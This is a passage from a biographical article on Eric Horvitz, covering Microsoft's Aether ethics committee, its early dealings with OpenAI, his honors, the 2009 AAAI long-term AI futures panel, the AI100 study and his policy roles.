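- affecting someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, work, housing or health care;
- restricting human rights, such as privacy or freedom of expression.

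The reviewers compared each case with earlier ones and passed the hardest to Aether's main committee. If questions remained, the committee took them to Microsoft's senior leaders, who made the final decision. The committee often gave them several options and the tradeoffs of each, much as a decision analyst sets out the choices and their likely results for a client.

In his lecture at Carnegie Mellon in April 2018, Horvitz said that "this committee has teeth". He said Microsoft had given up significant sales because of it and had put limits on other sales, for example by ruling out use for face recognition. He named no customers, and when GeekWire asked Microsoft for more detail, the company sent only a general statement. CIO Dive, which updated its article to clarify his remarks, wrote that the lost sales were to potential customers.

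In the Berkeley study, Newman, who interviewed Horvitz among others, found that Aether had helped write Microsoft's internal policy on defense contracts and had a role in a decision about facial recognition in a federal prison. VentureBeat does not report the outcome of the prison case. So the claims of influence come largely from people inside Microsoft, and without names or amounts, outsiders can't tell how much business the company turned away.

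In October 2018 Microsoft bid for JEDI, a very large Pentagon contract for cloud computing. In an anonymous letter, people describing themselves as employees argued that Microsoft's published principles required the project to go before Aether, its AI ethics committee. CRN's *Employees To Microsoft* quotes them accusing executives of being about to betray those principles for "short-term profits". Microsoft replied that it had already submitted the bid and could not verify the letter. According to Packt Hub, the writers also wanted Aether to review the company's cloud products, and complained that Microsoft had kept a contract with the immigration agency ICE despite employees' objections.

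If the letter was genuine, it suggests that even people inside Microsoft could not see what Aether had reviewed, though it does not prove that the committee had ignored JEDI. Employees also petitioned against selling HoloLens, the company's augmented-reality headset, to the Army. Executives answered that Microsoft would keep supplying the military (Fortune, 2019). Axios judged that Microsoft had still handled the subject better than Google, which had just disbanded an outside ethics board after a week of protest.

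In 2019 Aether helped set up an Office of Responsible AI, which took over the Sensitive Uses reviews and made them more formal. Aether continued to advise on new problems. In one project that year, it developed ways to certify where a photo or video came from and whether anyone had altered it. The project led to a collaboration with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and *The New York Times*.

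### OpenAI and the power of scale

OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, had been using Microsoft's cloud at a steep discount since 2016. In August 2017 its head, Sam Altman, asked for far more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, to build a system that could beat the best human teams at the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives balked at the cost, and the company declined.

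In January 2018, company leaders were still arguing by email over Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. The emails later became exhibits in a lawsuit against both companies by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. In one, quoted by GeekWire, Horvitz described a Skype call with another co-founder, Greg Brockman. Horvitz had suggested working together on "extending human intellect with AI" rather than on beating people at games. The call was friendly, but he sensed little interest. He suspected that the Dota project was meant to show AI crushing humans because Musk wanted people to worry about AI's power.

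Others had doubts too. Shum wrote that he had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) at first attributed another email in the thread to Horvitz, then corrected the attribution to the cloud executive Jason Zander. GeekWire notes that Musk's side chose the exhibits to support his case, so they are only part of the record.

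Horvitz was also at one of the first meetings between technical leaders from Microsoft and OpenAI about a possible collaboration. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sketched on a whiteboard how the company would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking. This surprised Horvitz, who told GeekWire in 2024 that OpenAI had seemed to be trying things that "maybe were unrealistic, and not as scientifically based".

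He also admitted that, in machine learning, Microsoft's own researchers "hadn't fully grokked yet the power of the scale". They had not thought hard about how far essentially the same methods would go with more data and computation. Altman had made a similar argument in 2017, when he wrote that the Dota work would bring major breakthroughs but needed huge amounts of computing. OpenAI's bet on getting vastly more computation contrasted with much of Horvitz's career, which he had spent on how to do well with limited computation.

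Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, reached a similar conclusion in June 2019. He told Gates and chief executive Satya Nadella in an email that he had been wrong to dismiss rivals' game-playing systems. Google had used the infrastructure behind such work to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Scott and the finance chief, Amy Hood, then asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. In their memo, GeekWire reports, they warned that Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make its own program slow and risky.

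Gates wanted the company to build its own AI instead. Microsoft announced the deal in July 2019, and Nadella later testified that he and Scott had driven the decision to invest. None of the published documents shows Horvitz playing a leading part in the deal, although he ran most of the company's research labs at the time.

### The March 2020 reorganization

Shum left Microsoft in February 2020, and Scott took over his responsibilities. In March the company made Horvitz its first chief scientific officer and put Lee in charge of Microsoft Research, as GeekWire reports. Horvitz no longer ran the labs. He wrote on LinkedIn that his new job was to provide "cross-company leadership" on scientific trends and on questions involving science, technology and society.

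## Honors, the AAAI presidency and studies of AI's effects on society

By 2020 Horvitz had worked outside Microsoft on questions of technology and society for more than a decade. Several scientific societies also honored him in those years, mostly for his research.

One of Horvitz's honors was election to the National Academy of Engineering, which advises the US government alongside the national academies of sciences and medicine. No one can apply to join; existing members nominate and elect candidates. MIT News' *NAE names new members* quotes the grounds for election, which include contributions to engineering research or practice and the "pioneering of new and developing fields of technology". *National Academy of Engineering elects new Members* (Lazowska, 2013) puts the academy at roughly 2,000 members and Horvitz's class at 69, plus 11 foreign associates.

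Two broader learned societies also elected Horvitz. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, founded in 1780, elects artists as well as scientists. It elected him in 2011 (*Eric Joel Horvitz*), in a class of 179 people (Knies, *Horvitz Joins American Academy of Arts and Sciences*). The American Philosophical Society, founded in 1743, elected him in 2018 as one of 35 new members (*Members Elected in 2018*, 2019). It had 1,013 members in 2019 (*APS Announces 2019 Class of New Members*, 2019).

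The remaining honors came from computer scientists. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named Horvitz a Fellow in 2014 for achievements in computing, according to ACM SIGAI's *ACM Fellows*. SIGCHI, the ACM's group for human-computer interaction, elected him to its CHI Academy. He also received AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize, a $10,000 award given every two years for experimental AI research in real-world settings. The ACM and AAAI jointly gave him the 2015 Allen Newell Award, which recognizes work that ranges widely within computer science or connects it to other fields. Wright (2016) covered the April 2016 announcement in *ACM Recognizes Former CCC Council Member Eric Horvitz*. Earlier winners listed in ACM SIGAI's *Allen Newell Award* include Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks.

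| Year | Honor | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | Insights into intelligence from research on sensing, reasoning, decisions under uncertainty and human-computer interaction; widely used applications |
| 2013 | National Academy of Engineering | "Computational mechanisms for decision making under uncertainty and with bounded resources" |
| 2013 | CHI Academy | Research that joins human-computer interaction and AI, including principles of mixed-initiative interaction |
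| 2014 | ACM Fellow | Contributions to AI and human-computer interaction |
| 2015 | Feigenbaum Prize | Computational models of perception, reflection and action, and their use in urgent decisions and in information, traffic and healthcare systems |
| 2015 | Allen Newell Award | Principles and models of sensing, reflection and rational action that span computing and decision science |
| 2018 | American Philosophical Society | None |

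None of these reasons mentions the Office Assistant. Two of the prizes came wholly or partly from AAAI, which Horvitz had led a few years earlier. The academies' voters come from many fields, so his election is more independent evidence of his standing.

Some online profiles also list him as a member of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Medicine. This is probably a mistake, because Microsoft's biography lists seven bodies that elected him a fellow, and the National Academy of Engineering is the only national academy among them. The similar names of two other bodies on the list, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the American College of Medical Informatics, may explain the confusion. The college elected him in 2017, according to AMIA, the medical informatics association.

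### The panel on long-term AI futures

AAAI's members elected Horvitz president, and he served from 2007 to 2009. In 2008 he set up a panel to study AI's long-term effects on society and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Horvitz said in a 2009 New York Times article, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, that AAAI would have had to make some assessment sooner or later because so many people were talking about the rise of intelligent machines.

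Much of this talk concerned an "intelligence explosion". I. J. Good, the statistician whose ideas about the effort thinking takes had influenced Horvitz's thesis, suggested in 1965 that smart machines could design still smarter ones. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularized the idea and called the moment when machines overtake people the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to it, while Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found it unnerving. Horvitz told the *Times* that such ideas had some of the appeal of the Rapture, the belief that God will take the faithful to heaven.

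AAAI lists 25 panelists, including the two chairs. They included Gregory Cooper, who had worked with Horvitz on bounded conditioning, Thomas Dean, who had helped name anytime algorithms, and Andrew Ng. The panel split into three groups, which worked by email and phone for several months. David McAllester led the group on the pace of progress and the control of AI, and David Waltz led the one on ethics and law. Milind Tambe's group was to study disruptive advances and their timing, according to AAAI's page, but the panel's report describes the group's subject as shorter-term challenges.

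Nineteen of the panelists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, on February 21 and 22, 2009, according to AAAI, which ran the meeting. (The *Times* gives the date as February 25.) The choice of site was partly symbolic, because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms, and their meeting led to safety guidelines. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) admire the biologists for taking responsibility but stress that AI researchers were in a very different situation. The biologists faced rapid developments and had halted some experiments out of concern about possible hazards, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

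The panel was mostly skeptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. McAllester's group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to nearer problems. But the panelists saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely one was and what risks it would bring.

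These recommendations are in some tension, because the panel proposed to reassure people about a risk that some of its members thought needed more study. Horvitz and Selman never explain why the panel considered the risk low.

The other two groups were more specific. Tambe's group warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that used AI to learn about a person over a long period and then acted in secret. The panelists knew of no such attack but wanted defenses developed before one occurred. They also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly. Waltz's group asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did unexpected harm, and how machines that appeared to care about people would affect them.

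### How people received it

The *Times* ran its story on the front page and made the participants sound more worried than they do in the report. The story opened with scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Paul Berg, who had organized the 1975 meeting, told the paper that scientists should talk to the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. One panelist, Tom Mitchell, said the meeting had made him want to speak out about the amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

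McAllester, who led the group on control, disagreed with the report's general skepticism about the singularity. In Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts a conversation in which McAllester said that the singularity would definitely happen eventually and could happen within a couple of decades. It would require what McAllester called an AI chain reaction, in which a computer repeatedly builds a better version of itself. Fortnow thought the singularity would never happen, because he believed that people reason in ways computers cannot.

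Others objected to the choice of panelists. Wallach and Allen (2009) point out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that no one from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave morally, attended the meeting. They had a stake in the matter because they had just published a book on machine ethics, but the panel itself recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

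A 2012 book reprinted the report as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), followed by two replies. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, perhaps with help from neuroscience, and cited deep learning as a product of such work. He warned that dismissing scenarios of human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was friendlier to the report and agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was important. He considered it the best way to get a good outcome.

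In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalls that the panel had felt no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. About five years later, he says, many AI researchers thought progress was speeding up dramatically, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Neural networks were responsible for much of this change, which he admits the field had not predicted. Arel's reply therefore looks more accurate than the panel's confident view, at least on the pace of progress.

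The panel seems never to have published a final report. The 2012 reprint still describes one as not yet issued, and AAAI's page on the study has only the interim report and some slides.

### A study meant to last a century

Horvitz thought that many of the panel's questions were too large for a single study. In his memo *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he proposed a program that would run for a hundred years and build up an archive. He took the idea to Stanford in early 2014 because he thought a university would be the most stable host, and Stanford accepted it that June. Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015) reports that he and his wife, Mary, would pay for it. Their endowment was to support the study for as long as Stanford exists, according to Horvitz's slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

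Horvitz had this role because he proposed the study and funded it with a gift. In domain-b's *Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2015), Stanford's president, John Hennessy, says the university accepted the study because of its pioneering work in AI and its tradition of working across disciplines.

A standing committee with rotating members oversees the study, and a Stanford professor directs it. The first director was Russ Altman, a bioengineer and computer scientist. Every five years the committee recruits a separate panel and may give it terms of reference. The panel spends about a year assessing the state of AI and its effects, then publishes a report.

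In the memo, Horvitz suggests 18 topics, from privacy, law and jobs to warfare and the philosophy of mind. Under "Loss of control of AI systems", he asks whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could come to act against human wishes, how that might happen, and what research would make it less likely. He does not say that it will happen, but argues that study would help either way, by showing that the fears are groundless or by finding ways to reduce the danger. Under another heading, he raises the concern that premature fear of AI might slow or stop valuable research.

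Peter Stone, who had served on the AAAI panel, chaired the first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Before its report came out in September 2016, Hamilton, of AAAI, told colleagues that the theme was life in a typical North American city in 2030. A blog post of the same name as the study reproduces part of the report's summary. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that no one had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future. It made recommendations about technical expertise in government and research on fairness, security and privacy. Stone later said the panel had consciously decided to give no credence to superintelligence.

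Part of the difference is that Horvitz was asking about a century, while Stone's panel was looking about 15 years ahead, and a real threat could take longer than that to appear. But the panel also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, a claim that reaches well beyond 2030. It said this without doing the research Horvitz had proposed. His design allowed for this, since the panels work independently of him and later ones can disagree with earlier ones. A second report followed in 2021, and by May 2026 the study, called AI100, was about to publish a third.

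### Horvitz's own view of the risk

Horvitz's position in these years was between those of McAllester and Stone. He told NPR that he had mixed feelings about the singularity. He was building virtual receptionists, and he said that expecting one to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. He still thought superintelligence was worth studying, even if the chance of losing control was low, because the harm would be so great. By the reasoning of his thesis, a small probability of an enormous loss can justify a good deal of research, especially if the results could change what people do.

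In the 2014 memo, Horvitz also wrote that patients were dying unnecessarily because hospitals were failing to use AI methods that already worked. He expected delays in adopting AI to keep doing more harm than the dangers some people feared from it.

In an essay on receiving the Feigenbaum Prize, Horvitz named privacy and safety as two nearer-term concerns. Programs can combine harmless-looking public data, such as tweets, to infer things that people never meant to reveal about themselves. Systems that drive cars or control surgical robots would have to resist hackers and act in line with people's goals even in unforeseen situations. He was optimistic that better software engineering and AI safety research could solve these problems, though he thought much work remained.

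The same essay mentions an article he had written with Thomas Dietterich, a member of the 2009 panel who had since become AAAI's president. They wrote that an AI system has to work out what people mean instead of "carrying out commands literally". A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible should still stop at red lights. Horvitz had worked on a modest version of this problem in Lookout, his scheduling program, where a wrong guess wasted a few seconds of the user's time. A car's mistakes can be fatal, and it may not have time to ask what its passenger wants.

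### The Partnership on AI and its critics

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Wright says it aimed to bring the industry together to discuss how AI could benefit humanity. Horvitz was one of its founders and chaired its board, according to Microsoft's biography. Wright calls him a longtime leading voice in AI safety and ethics.

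Bodies like this one, and like Microsoft's own Aether committee, drew the objection that companies were writing their own rules. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, made this argument in *Nature* in May 2019. He accepted that companies had to contribute to the debate but did not want them to control research on how their products affect society. He argued that such research needed public money and independent review.

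The Partnership's defenders could point to its membership, which came to include universities and civil-society groups as well as companies, and to its critical 2019 report on the risk scores that American courts use when deciding whom to detain. The report only partly answers the objection, because the founding companies were not the main sellers of those scores. A report that threatened an important product of one of its funders would be a harder test. Horvitz said in defense of Aether that it had cost Microsoft significant sales. This addresses the objection more directly, but outsiders could not check it.

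### Advising the government

In November 2016, Horvitz testified about AI's progress, promise and difficulties before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz. The four witnesses included Greg Brockman of OpenAI, with whom Horvitz later discussed a collaboration.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defense and security. Horvitz, a congressional appointee according to Microsoft's biography, was one of its 15 members and led its work on ethical and trustworthy AI.

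The commission had a conflict of interest similar to the one Benkler had described. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its members included senior executives from Amazon and Oracle. Both companies, like Microsoft, had bid for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. The best argument for appointing these members is that few people outside the industry knew as much about building large AI systems, but they were advising the government on a market in which their employers competed. The commission was still at work when Horvitz became chief scientific officer in March 2020, and it issued its final report a year later.
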